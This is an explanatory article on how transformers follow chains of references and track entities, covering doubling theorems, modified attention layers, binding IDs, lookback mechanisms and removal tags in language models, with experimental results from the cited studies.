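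An example of an eight-hop chain is a = 5, b = a, c = b, d = c, e = d, f = e, g = f, h = g, followed by a query for h.

| Round | Forward passing: variables with the value 5 | Backward following: h leads to | Doubling: h leads to | Doubling: variables with the value 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | g | g | a |
| 1 | a, b | f | f | a, b |
| 2 | a to c | e | d | a to d |
| 3 | a to d | d | 5 | a to h |
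| 4 | a to e | c | | |
| 5 | a to f | b | | |
| 6 | a to g | a | | |
| 7 | a to h | 5 | | |

Both one-hop methods take seven rounds, and doubling takes three. In the third round of doubling, h's pointer leads to d, which already has the value 5 because its own pointer was updated in the earlier rounds. Doubling works only if it updates every variable's pointer, including those of variables not in the query. This suits a transformer, which already processes all positions in parallel.

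### The k-hop theorem

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied doubling on a task that repeats the induction head's lookup k times. For example, the sequence baebcabebdea ends in a. The previous a is followed by b, so the one-hop answer is b. The nearest b before that one is followed by c, so the two-hop answer is c. There is no earlier c, so a third hop has no answer.

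They proved that a transformer can solve this task for any k with

⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Eight hops take five layers and a thousand take eleven. One head per layer is enough, and the vectors don't need to get wider as the text or k grows. The theorem assumes logarithmic precision, as the circuit limit does, and at most N different symbols in a text of N tokens. It also lets the network apply any function at all to a single position, and a different one at each position. It therefore counts the rounds of communication between positions but not the difficulty of the work within each.

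Much shallower networks probably can't do the same. This part of the proof relies on a conjecture that parallel computers whose machines each hold only a small part of the input need a number of rounds proportional to log N to tell one ring of N points from two rings of N/2 points. If the conjecture is true, a transformer needs a number of layers proportional to log k when k grows as a power of N no larger than the square root of N, unless the transformer's width times its number of heads grows almost as fast as k.

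Recurrent networks follow swaps well but have no such advantage here. Sanford and colleagues proved that a recurrent network needs either k layers or memory that grows in proportion to N/k⁶. Its fixed-size memory can hold a few shuffled values but may not hold the links in a long text.

### Doubling in trained models

Sanford and colleagues also trained transformers with two to six layers on sequences of 100 tokens, mixing hop counts from 0 to 16. The two-layer model handled one hop, and each extra layer doubled the number, to two, four, eight and then 16 hops with six layers. The theorem's formula allows somewhat more, with up to three hops for three layers, seven for four and 15 for five.

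The attention patterns also looked like doubling. When the four-layer model solved four-hop problems, heads in its second and third layers attended one hop back, which gave each position its two-hop result. Heads in the fourth layer attended two hops back, where they could pick up that position's two-hop result, for a total of four hops. On 16-hop problems, the same model got 61% of the tokens wrong, and its deeper layers showed no clear pattern.

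The six-layer model matched the proof less closely. On one 16-hop example, the plotted heads in layers 2 to 6 attended 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops back, while the proof uses 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The researchers compared attention patterns but did not patch the model. Width may also have helped. The vectors had 128 entries for a text of only 100 tokens, and doubling the width and the number of heads improved results about as much as adding a layer.

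The mixture of easy and hard problems was probably important. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* proves that a transformer can learn efficiently from chains that gradually get longer, or from chains of all those lengths at once.

Trained models have used both approaches, forward passing for assignments and something close to doubling for the k-hop task. The training conditions may explain the difference. Wu and colleagues' model had 12 layers for at most four hops, which is enough to make one hop at a time, but a six-layer model has too few layers to make 16 hops that way.

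Studies of models that search graphs show a similar split. In a graph, one point can lead to several others, so the model has to find which of them lead to the goal. According to *Spectral Journey* (2025), Brinkmann and colleagues found in 2024 that six-layer models trained to find paths in trees learned to repeat one step from layer to layer. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes an algorithm closer to doubling. The vector for each point stores the set of points reachable from it. In each layer, attention finds a point at the edge of this set and adds everything reachable from there, so the set can double in size.

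Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved in November 2026 how far doubling can extend such a search. Their model explores a graph depth first, which means that it follows one branch until it hits a dead end and then backs up. Before each move, it checks whether the goal lies within a certain distance. With k layers, where k is at least 3, this distance is

1 + 2^(k−3) hops.

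In a model with k layers, the first two layers copy the links and collect each point's direct neighbours, each of the next k − 3 layers doubles the range, and the last layer picks the move. A six-layer model can therefore reach 9 hops ahead, and a twelve-layer model can reach 513.

Ma and Sojoudi set the weights of the doubling network by hand, so they did not prove that a transformer learns to double, despite the paper's title. Their theorem about learning covers a two-layer network that writes out its search one move at a time and searches only as far as the next point. They fixed this network's first layer before training the network on relabelled copies of a single graph.

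### Changing attention to follow chains

Some researchers have changed the attention mechanism so that one layer can follow several hops. Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2024), in *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking*, start from the table of attention weights, A, in which each row shows where one token attends. Multiplying A by itself gives the places two hops away, a third factor gives those three hops away, and so on. Their layer, ChaCAL, adds up all these powers:

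A + γA² + γ²A³ + … = A(I − γA)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and γ, usually 0.9, gives longer paths less weight. The layer multiplies the result by 1 − γ and applies it to the values, as ordinary attention would do with A.

If every token attends only to the next link of its chain, it receives 10% of the value one hop away, 9% of the value two hops away and about 4.8% of the value eight hops away. The output therefore mixes values from the whole chain, and the rest of the network has to extract the answer. Since tokens attend only to earlier ones, the layer can compute its outputs in order, with each building on earlier ones. This makes it somewhat like a recurrent network that can draw on any earlier position.

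Fagnou and colleagues tested the layer on sequences of 128 numbers with chains of up to 15 references. They had proved that an ordinary transformer needs at least log₂(n + 1) layers to follow n references, or four layers for 15 references, if each layer can connect only items that refer to each other directly.

| Model | Layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 1 | 49.9% |
| Ordinary transformer | 2 | 77.6% |
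| Ordinary transformer | 3 | 90.9% |
| Ordinary transformer | 4 | 98.5% |
| Ordinary transformer | 5 | 100% |
| ChaCAL | 1 | 100% |

The benefit depended on how long the chains were. In stories where people repeatedly move the whole contents of one box to another, a two-layer model with ChaCAL in its second layer got all the boxes right in 99.1% of cases. A five-layer transformer did so in 97.0% and took about 1.75 times as long to train. In easier stories that usually name the objects, the two-layer model scored 70.6% and the five-layer transformer 84.6%. On ordinary text, GPT-2 with the new attention predicted slightly worse than the original after both had the same short extra training. That comparison favoured the original because its weights came from long training with standard attention.

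Other designs aim to reduce the computation attention requires without losing the ability to follow chains. Full attention compares every pair of tokens, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. Sanford and colleagues proved that two more efficient kinds, one that approximates the table of weights and one that mostly attends to nearby tokens, need k layers for k hops unless they give up most of their reduction in computation. *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) proves that its own efficient version, ANNA, still needs only a number of layers proportional to log k.

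*Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (Eitan, Yehudai and Maron, 2026) studies hybrids such as Olmo Hybrid, which have one full attention layer for every few recurrent ones. In its task, the model receives several lookup tables and a starting item, looks up the item in one table, looks up the result in the next, and so on. The paper proves that a block with a single attention layer needs a size of at least about √n to combine even two tables of n entries, whatever its recurrent layers compute.

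The proposed solution, MuRA, reuses the attention layer's results. For each token, it collects the earlier tokens with the highest attention scores, then the highest-scoring tokens for each of those, and so on for m hops. The layers that follow need less compute and can attend to everything in this collection. One such block can combine m tables without growing wider or deeper as the tables get longer, but combining m + 1 tables again requires a size that grows with n. In experiments with m from 1 to 4, trained models were almost perfect on up to m tables and performed poorly on more. Unlike doubling, MuRA adds only one hop for each extra round of retrieval.

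## How pretrained models look up which value belongs to which entity

Wu and colleagues' small transformer was trained only on assignments. Models trained on ordinary text also have to connect names with values, for example in "The apple is in Box C and the book is in Box F." To complete "Box F contains the", a model needs the link between each object and its box. A list of the objects and boxes in the text isn't enough, because it would be the same if the apple and the book changed places. Researchers call this link a binding, the box an entity, and the object its attribute or value.

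Nothing changes after the first description here, so the model only has to look up a link that the text states outright. The model has to represent that link in the vectors it computes while processing the text. The link can't come from the model's weights, which store what it learned in training, because another text could put the book in a different box.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models attach matching internal labels, called binding IDs, to things that belong together. In their main task, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, and the model has to name Bob's city. In their account, the model marks Alice and France with one binding ID and Bob and Thailand with another. To answer, it finds the country with the same ID as Bob and names its capital.

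They also proposed that a binding ID is a vector that the model simply adds to its representation of the word:

- Alice: f(Alice) + b₁, and France: g(France) + c₁
- Bob: f(Bob) + b₂, and Thailand: g(Thailand) + c₂

The vectors b₁ and c₁ together form the first ID, with one version for entities and one for attributes.

They tested this account with activation patching. If the account is right, each word's part of the binding is stored at that word, a property they call factorizability. Suppose they replace the vectors for France with those for Italy, taken from another description where Italy was also the first country. The model should then place Alice in Rome and leave Bob in Bangkok. Such replacements had the predicted effect for both names and countries. However, according to *Slot Machines* (2026), a single token position can represent several entities, most reliably the current one and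 the one before it, so a word's position may hold more than its own information.

The account also predicts position independence: the lookup should depend on the IDs, not on the words' positions. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt changed the position numbers that transformers use to compute attention, gradually moving Alice and Bob past each other. Fully swapping their positions hardly affected the answers, whereas it would have reversed them if the model had matched names to countries by position. Countries with later positions became slightly more probable whichever person they belonged to, which the researchers interpret as a general bias. The IDs could still reflect the order of the pairs in the text, because the model had computed them before the positions changed.

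In the most direct test, Feng and Steinhardt swapped the IDs. They subtracted the first country's vector from the second's and averaged the result over 500 samples, which cancels out the particular countries and leaves the difference between the two IDs. They added this difference to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's, then did the same for the names. The table shows how often LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta, still answered according to the original description.

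| IDs exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Between the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Between the names | 0% | 1% |
| Between both | 97% | 99% |

Exchanging one set of IDs reversed the links, and exchanging both restored them. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

Binding IDs also transferred between tasks. In a task with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the IDs with ones from a different task. Accuracy was 71% with IDs from questions about coloured shapes, compared with 88% with IDs from the same task and 33% for guessing. It was only 47% with IDs from short biographies, whose attributes are several tokens long. Replacing IDs worked better in larger models, but Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task that the model solved in another way.

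*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) then found that binding depends on a few directions in the vectors, and that these directions mainly encode order. Later work calls these order markers ordering IDs. Each one indicates whether something was the first, second or third of its kind in the text, regardless of its name.

### The attention heads that find the object

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for the attention heads that retrieve an object from one of seven boxes. The descriptions named the object first, as in "The apple is in Box F", and the query named the box first, so the model could not just repeat an earlier phrase. In Llama-7B, the researchers used a form of activation patching that replaces only what one head passes on to another. They found 72 heads in four groups, which work in this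 order:

| Group | Where the heads act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Structure Reader | the box's label in the description | collect information from the surrounding phrase |
| Position Detector | the box's label in the query | pick up the position of the right object |
| Position Transmitter | the last token | bring that position to the last token |
| Value Fetcher | the last token | attend to the object at that position and retrieve it |

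These 72 heads were enough to match the full model's 66% accuracy when the researchers replaced the output of every other head with its average. Guessing would give 14%. The researchers left the MLPs unchanged, so the result shows which heads move the information but not which other computations the task needs.

The heads could have passed on the box's label, the object or the object's position. To find out which, Prakash and colleagues ran the model on a text with a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C, followed by a query about Box C. They then copied the output of selected heads into a run on a second text, which had a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, followed by a query about Box X. When they copied the output of Position Detector or Position Transmitter heads, the answer tended to change from the document to the cross. The second text contains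 neither Box C nor a computer, so these heads must have carried the object's position, which was third. About 70% of the heads in each group encoded position.

The group names are approximate. The researchers couldn't use patching to establish what the Structure Readers do, so they named this group after its attention patterns. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an AI system re-examine the circuit, and it found several Value Fetchers that did not consistently behave as originally described.

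Fine-tuning on arithmetic improved the lookup, although the training examples didn't involve boxes. Goat and FLoat, two versions of Llama-7B trained this way, got 82% of the box questions right. With only the original 72 heads, Goat reached 73% and FLoat 72%. A new search in these models found circuits of 175 heads that included most of the original 72.

To find where the improvement came from, Prakash and colleagues ran both models on the same text and copied head outputs from the fine-tuned model into the original. Copying only the Value Fetchers' outputs raised the original model's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model, and copying the Position Transmitters' outputs also helped considerably. Copying between models works only if both represent the information in compatible ways, so fine-tuning seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism rather than replaced it.

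### The lookback mechanism

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, followed the ordering IDs from the description to the answer. They studied questions about what a character in a story believes, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They found that the model repeatedly uses one kind of retrieval, which they call a lookback:

1. A token early in the text holds some reference information, the source.
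2. Attention copies the source to a second token, where the copy serves as an address. The same token holds a payload, which is information the model may need later.
3. Attention also copies the source to a token further on, where the copy serves as a pointer.
4. An attention head compares the pointer with the addresses. The pointer forms the head's query and each address forms a key. The head attends to the token whose address matches and brings back its payload.

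The address and pointer only need to match after the head has transformed them, so they can be different vectors. A lookback copies its source information to both ends of the link, while an induction head copies information to only one.

Storing addresses beside information that might be useful prepares the model for many possible questions. Similarly, Wu and colleagues' model kept a variable's name beside its value.

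### Two characters and two drinks

In the story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model must answer what Carla believes the cup contains. It gives separate ordering IDs to characters, containers and drinks, so Bob, the bottle and beer each get the first ID of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee each get the second. It then needs two lookbacks to find the answer.

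| | Binding lookback | Answer lookback |
|---|---|---|
| Source | "second character" and "second container" | "second drink" |
| Address, at the token "coffee" | copies of both IDs | a copy of that ID |
| Pointer, at the last token | copies of both IDs | a copy of that ID |
| Payload | "second drink" | the word "coffee" |

The binding lookback retrieves only the ordering ID of the drink that belongs to Carla and the cup. The answer lookback then uses this ID as its pointer to retrieve the word for the drink. If the question were about Carla and the bottle, the binding lookback's pointer would combine "second character" with "first container", and no address would match. The correct answer would then be "unknown", because Carla doesn't know what Bob put in the bottle.

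To test for the answer lookback's pointer, Prakash and colleagues wrote a second story in which the characters and containers appear in the opposite order and the drinks are new. Carla now comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the correct answer to the same question is "tea". They then copied the vector at the last token from the model's run on the second story into its run on the original. If the vector held the word "tea", the answer would change from "coffee" to "tea". If it held only "first drink", the model would look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is the wrong answer for both stories.

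Copying the vector at any layer from 34 to 52 consistently produced the answer "beer". Copying it after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories. The last token therefore holds a pointer before it holds the word, and the answer lookback happens between layers 52 and 56. This result is stronger evidence than an ordinary patch that transfers the second story's answer would give, because few other explanations would predict "beer".

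The researchers used further patches to locate the earlier steps. The character and container tokens hold their ordering IDs in layers 20 to 34. Changing these IDs made the model choose the other drink, but only when the researchers kept the vectors at the drink tokens fixed. Otherwise the addresses and pointers changed together and still matched. Patching the addresses and payloads of the binding lookback at the drink tokens had the strongest effect in layers 33 to 38.

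If the story also states that one character can observe the other, the model uses a third lookback, the visibility lookback. It attaches a marker to that sentence and later uses the marker to retrieve information about the observed character. The researchers suspect that the payload is the character's ordering ID, but they couldn't confirm this using stories with only two characters.

The same mechanism appeared in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, and in Qwen2.5-14B it also handled stories with three characters, containers and drinks. These two models and the one studied first were the only three of 15 to exceed 80% accuracy both with and without statements about who could observe whom. The patching experiments used only stories whose questions the model answered correctly. The lookbacks therefore explain how capable models succeed on short stories, but not why other models fail.

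### Three signals in longer lists

With two or three items, an ordering ID is enough to pick out the right one. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups and found that models combine three signals:

- The positional signal gives the place of the right group in the list.
- The lexical signal gives the name in the question, which the model matches with the group that contains it.
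- The reflexive signal points directly to the answer's own token.

All three normally lead to the same answer, so the researchers wrote pairs of texts for which they lead to different answers. In the first text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the vector at the last token from the second text's run into the first text's run, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer.

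| What the model uses from the copied vector | Lookup in the first text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional signal | the second group | jam |
| Lexical signal | the group with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive signal | the token "pie" | pie |
| Nothing | the original question about Tim | tea |

The reflexive signal is useful when the question is reversed. For "Who loves tea?", the model has to retrieve "Tim", which comes before "tea" in the sentence. A token can't attend to later tokens, so the vector at "Tim" can't contain "tea" for the question to match. But the vector at "tea" can store a pointer to "Tim", which the model retrieves when it processes the question.

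The model could also have answered "pie" because the vector already contained that word rather than a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the second text so that its answer, "cod", did not appear in the first. Copying the vector then failed to make the model say "cod", as expected if the vector contained a pointer to a word missing from the first text. Copying it one layer later did make the model say "cod", because by then the vector contained the word itself.

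In lists of 20 groups, the positional signal almost completely determined the answer near the beginning and the end, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the position it indicated. The lexical and reflexive signals were more exact. The model relied mainly on the lexical signal when the answer was the last item in its group, mainly on the reflexive signal when it was the first, and on both when it was between two other items.

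The researchers summarised this in a formula that gives each group i a score:

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) × [i = l] + w_ref(r) × [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups that the three signals indicate. N is a bell curve centred on p, with a width σ that depends on p. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w and the width σ come from fitting the formula to patching results. A higher score means a more probable answer.

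They fitted the formula to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, using sentences about musicians at a festival. They then compared the formula's predictions with the model's probabilities on combinations of p, l and r not used for fitting. A similarity of 1 would mean identical probabilities.

| Formula | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| All three signals, with a bell curve for position | 0.95 |
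| All three signals, with position pointing to exactly one group | 0.85 |
| Lexical and reflexive signals only | 0.67 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.50 |
| Position only, pointing to exactly one group | 0.44 |

A purely positional account does worse than equal probabilities because it assigns all the probability to one group, which is often wrong. The 0.95 figure measures the formula's agreement with probabilities averaged over 150 patches for each combination, not the share of individual answers it predicts. The broader pattern is better supported, since it appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers tested two of these models on all ten tasks and the other seven on two tasks.

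### Why the middle of a list is harder

The vectors for neighbouring groups in the middle of a list are hard to tell apart. Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained linear probes to read a group's position from the vectors at its tokens and at the last token. The first and last groups were easy to identify, but those in the middle overlapped, increasingly so as the list grew from 5 to 20 groups. An attention head looking up the tenth group may therefore also attend to the ninth or eleventh.

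*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) studied this geometry in lists of facts about who eats what. Zhou measured how the vector at the last token changes when the question switches from the first fact to the second, and averaged this change over many lists. Adding the average to a question about the first fact of a new list tends to make the model answer with the second fact. Across all such switches among four facts, the method selected the intended fact in 84.1% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 53.9% in Gemma-3-4B and 36.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding random directions instead almost never worked.

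The models track position by the order of facts rather than names. If Alice and Bob eat the apple and Carol eats the pear, Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96% of such cases in each model, the vector after the question was closer to the typical vector for the fact's position than to the one for the name's position. Zhou also found that the first fact is the easiest to reach and that the vectors for later facts crowd together. Zhou suggests that this crowding explains why the positional signal is noisy in long lists.

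Zhou concludes that models find a fact by its order rather than by the name in the question. This fits short lists, where Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found a strong positional signal, but the lexical signal matters more in the middle of longer lists. Even with four facts, the success rate in Llama-3.1-8B was low, so the model may also use other signals.

A noisy positional signal doesn't have to cause mistakes, because the other signals normally indicate the same answer. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional signal agree with the lexical or reflexive one, the model consistently chose the item they shared. But when the researchers inserted up to 500 tokens of unrelated sentences between neighbouring groups, about 10,000 in total, the lexical signal weakened, and the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this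 could explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

### Fixed links and changing contents

A model needs to look up the links between entities and values to track changes, but being able to look them up doesn't show that it can update those links. Suppose the opening example continued with "Swap the contents of the two boxes." Box F would now contain the apple, but the original IDs would still link it to the book, so a model that only matched those IDs would give the wrong answer.

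None of the main experiments tests whether a model can replace an earlier link. Prakash and colleagues' seven boxes never change, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues state each link once. Bob and Carla do fill their containers, but only once each. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, point out that earlier work had not fully examined explicit changes. They report that after a swap, models keep the original links and redirect the lookup when the question arrives.

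## Boxes whose contents change

*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) introduced a task that tests whether models can keep track of objects that are moved, when looking up where they started is not enough. Tang and colleagues later used a version of the task to study how pretrained models do this. The models they examined seem to gather the relevant facts all at once after the question is asked, rather than keep an up-to-date record of every box, which leads to some predictable mistakes.

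### The boxes task

Each text describes the contents of seven boxes and then up to 12 updates, each of which puts objects into a box, removes them or moves them to another box. The model must then complete a sentence such as "Box 2 contains". Kim and Schuster drew from 100 everyday objects and placed them at random, at most three to a box, so knowing where such objects are usually kept doesn't help. They asked about every box before the first update and after each of the 12, which makes 91 questions per text.

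Each update affects at most two boxes, so the right answer is often the original contents. Kim and Schuster therefore sorted the questions by how many updates had changed the box being asked about. GPT-3 and Google's Flan-T5 mostly repeated the original contents. GPT-3.5 did better, and after seven updates to the box it still gave the complete contents in more than a quarter of cases. Its accuracy fell quickly towards chance when some updates moved "the contents" of a box without naming the objects.

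GPT-3.5 had trained on code, and Kim and Schuster suspected that this made the difference, because programmers have to keep track of variables. OpenAI had published little about the training, so *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) compared open models with versions that had received extra training on code. The extra code clearly helped Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters and DeepSeek with 7 billion, but made little difference to Llama 2 with 7 billion and Gemma with 8 billion. Extra training on mathematics brought no consistent benefit. FLoat, the Llama model trained on arithmetic, was much better than the original Llama at looking up fixed contents, but it correctly answered only 5.9% of the questions with at least one update, compared with 4.3% for the original. These comparisons are now mainly of historical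 interest, because developers routinely train general models on code.

### Beakers and Othello boards

A correct answer doesn't show when the model worked it out. The model could update a record of what is in each box as it reads, or work out the contents only when it reaches the question. Some earlier probing studies seemed to support the idea that models keep a running record.

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, studied BART and T5, two models whose encoders read a text in both directions. One set of texts described seven beakers of coloured liquid, followed by instructions to pour, mix or drain them. A probe recovered a beaker's complete current contents about 75% of the time from the vectors at the beaker's first mention. However, a rule that ignored every instruction would have scored 62.7%, because that share of the beakers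 still had their original contents.

Kim and Schuster reanalysed these results. They set aside the unchanged beakers and those that ended up empty, because an instruction to drain a beaker already reveals the answer. That left 12.4% of the cases, and the probe got only 3.1% of them right, compared with 86.8% of the easy cases. They found similar problems in the paper's other experiments.

The evidence from Othello, a board game, is much stronger. Placing a disc flips any opposing discs in an unbroken line between it and another of the player's discs, so one move can change many squares. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, written only as lists of the squares played. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. When they excluded all games starting with one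 of the four possible opening moves from training, the rate was still only 0.02%, so the model had not memorised the games.

A nonlinear probe could read whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate as low as 1.7%, while a linear probe always got more than 20% wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probe had been trained to predict the wrong quantity. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, and a linear probe can read this with up to 99.6% accuracy. The disc's colour depends on both its owner and whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't combine the two in the necessary way because it only computes a weighted sum.

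The network also uses this record to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues changed the recorded owner of a square by adding a single direction to the vectors, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors with the edit and 2.72 without it. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the training with seven model families, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and compared their internal vectors with one another. The paper considers this comparison more direct evidence for a board representation.

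Even the Othello network can't update the board one move per layer, since a game has up to 60 moves and the network has eight layers. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes found all the legal moves before the layer where the whole board became readable. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also learned a shortcut for the endgame, when most of the few empty squares are legal moves.

Representing the board helped the Othello network in training, because it had to predict a legal move at every step. A language model can predict most of the words in a text about boxes without tracking what any box contains. The Othello results therefore show that a transformer can learn to represent a changing state, but not that ordinary training leads it to track the contents of boxes.

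### Four hypotheses about when the model tracks

Tang and colleagues mainly studied CodeLlama-13B, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on code, and repeated many of the tests on Llama-3.1-70B or Gemma-2-2B. They compared two hypotheses about how models track state from token to token and two about how they track it from layer to layer.

| Hypothesis | What linear probes should find |
|---|---|
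| The model updates the state of all boxes as it reads | At the last token, the location of every object |
| The model gathers facts about one box once the question names it | At the last token, the contents of the queried box but not the locations of other objects |
| The model applies the updates to the queried box one after another, in successive layers | Earlier contents of the box in earlier layers, and the final contents later |
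| The model combines the updates in parallel | Earlier and final contents in about the same layers, with the earlier ones less accurate |

In the earlier example, Box 1 starts with the peach and gains a watch and then the apple, while the clock stays in Box 2. The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the probes read the vector at this last "the".

To test the first two hypotheses, Tang and colleagues trained a global and a local probe for each of the 100 objects. The global probe for the clock should output the clock's location, Box 2. The local probe only predicts whether the clock is in Box 1, so it should output "no". Most objects never appear in a given text and are easy to classify, so the main scores count only the objects that appear.

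In CodeLlama, the global probes stayed below 30% accuracy (chance was about 12%), while the local probes reached nearly 90% (chance was about 50%). Another set of probes could detect which objects the text had mentioned, so the last token carries some information about the other boxes' objects, but that information isn't organized by box. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

The 90% figure overstates how well the local probes worked, because most of the objects in a text are not in the queried box. The probes detected 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they placed there were correct. At the box's number, two words earlier in the question, these figures were only 36% and 9%. Probes at the box numbers in the updates were also poor at identifying what each box held at that point. The model therefore seems to assemble the contents only after the question names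 the box.

To test the hypotheses about layers, Tang and colleagues trained probes to read what the queried box had held earlier. In the example, Box 1 first holds the peach, then the peach and the watch, and finally the peach, the watch and the apple. If each layer applied one update, the probes for the earliest contents should do best in the earliest layers. Instead, all the probes improved at around the same depth, and those for earlier contents were less accurate. They conclude that the model combines the updates in parallel at the end of the text.

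A failed linear probe is weak evidence on its own, as the Othello studies show, and the boxes' contents could also be spread over many tokens. The case for late gathering is stronger because Tang and colleagues also traced how the model handles individual updates and correctly predicted new errors from what they found.

Late gathering also occurs in arithmetic. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, studied problems that models answer without written steps. They prevented every token but the last from doing problem-specific computation in the early layers, let those tokens send information to the last token in only a few middle layers, and left the rest of the calculation to the last token. The models still solved a wide variety of problems accurately.

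### Putting an object into a box

When an update puts a new object into a box, the model looks it up in much the same way as it does for fixed contents. Attention heads pass along the object's position in the text and then retrieve the word. Tang and colleagues traced the heads for an original object and for one that an update had added. Both lookups used many of the same heads at the last token. The heads that first connect an object to its box were mostly different, but one set could largely replace the other. Both lookups also used the same directions in the vectors to pass on the position.

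On texts with one such update, CodeLlama's first word was a correct object 91% of the time, but its complete answer was right only 19% of the time. It often listed either the original objects or the added ones, but rarely both. The patching experiments covered only the first word of the answer, so they explain how the model finds one object but not how it lists them all.

### The removal tag

Removal is harder to study with activation patching, because the model succeeds by leaving a word out. Tang and colleagues therefore compared the model's score for each object with and without a removal sentence. The sentence raised the scores of most objects, perhaps because it made clear that the answer should be one of them. The removed object's score rose much less, so that object fell in the ranking.

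This also happened, though less strongly, when the object was removed from a box other than the one in the question. For example, suppose the banana is in Box 0, and the apple and the cake are in Box 1. "Remove the apple from Box 1" doesn't change what Box 0 contains, but it still lowered the apple's rank when the question was about Box 0. The effect also appeared in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, which Tang and colleagues list as models without code training, so code training is probably not the cause.

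They suspected that the model attaches a removal tag, an internal mark that later makes it avoid the object. To look for the tag, they trained a probe for each pairing of the seven boxes and 100 objects. Each probe classified the object as never in the box, currently in it, or removed from it. In the early layers, the probes could tell these cases apart at both the object's name and the box's number. The tag appeared only in the sentence about that removal, and the model did not build up a list of removed objects over later sentences.

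A readable tag might still have no effect on the model's answer, so they erased it by editing one vector to remove the components the probes relied on, then let the model continue. This is like patching, but it removes information instead of replacing it. When they erased the tag at "jar" in "Remove the jar from Box 2", the model often included the jar in its answer again and still named the other objects. Erasing the tag at the box's number didn't make the model include the jar again. The model therefore uses the tag on the object, even though the information at the box's number would be more precise.

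Word order helps explain why this tag is global, meaning that it acts on the object in every box. The vector at "jar" can't contain information about the "Box 2" that comes after it, so it can mark the jar as removed but not specify which box it was removed from. This causes no mistakes in the original task, because there is never more than one jar and every removal names the right box.

Tang and colleagues could not determine how the last token uses the tag. If the tag worked through the object's position, copying a removal sentence from a text with a different order would make the model leave out a different object. This happened in only about 15% of cases. The model also seems to have a way of suppressing an object in a single box, but it is too weak to override the global tag.

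### Moving an object

A move combines a removal from one box with an addition to another. In "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", the model puts a removal tag on "apple" and a mark on the "1" that links the apple to Box 1. Erasing the tag made the apple reappear in answers about Box 0, and erasing the mark made the apple disappear from answers about Box 1.

This explanation is incomplete, because a global removal tag should suppress the apple in Box 1 too. The link to the new box presumably outweighs the tag when the model gets a move right, but the experiments don't show how the two combine.

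### Three predicted failures

A tag that ignores boxes should cause mistakes in situations that the original task never includes. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three such situations:

- Someone tries to remove an object from the wrong box. The hat is in Box 3, the text includes "Remove the hat from Box 0", and the question is about Box 3.
- Two boxes contain the same kind of object. There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, someone removes the pill from Box 0, and the question is about Box 3.
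- Someone removes an object and then puts it into another box. The question is about the new box.

The table shows how often each model wrongly left the object out, and how often erasing the tag corrected the mistake.

| Situation | Failures, 13B | Failures, 70B | Corrected, 13B | Corrected, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Same object in two boxes | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
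| Object removed and put elsewhere | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

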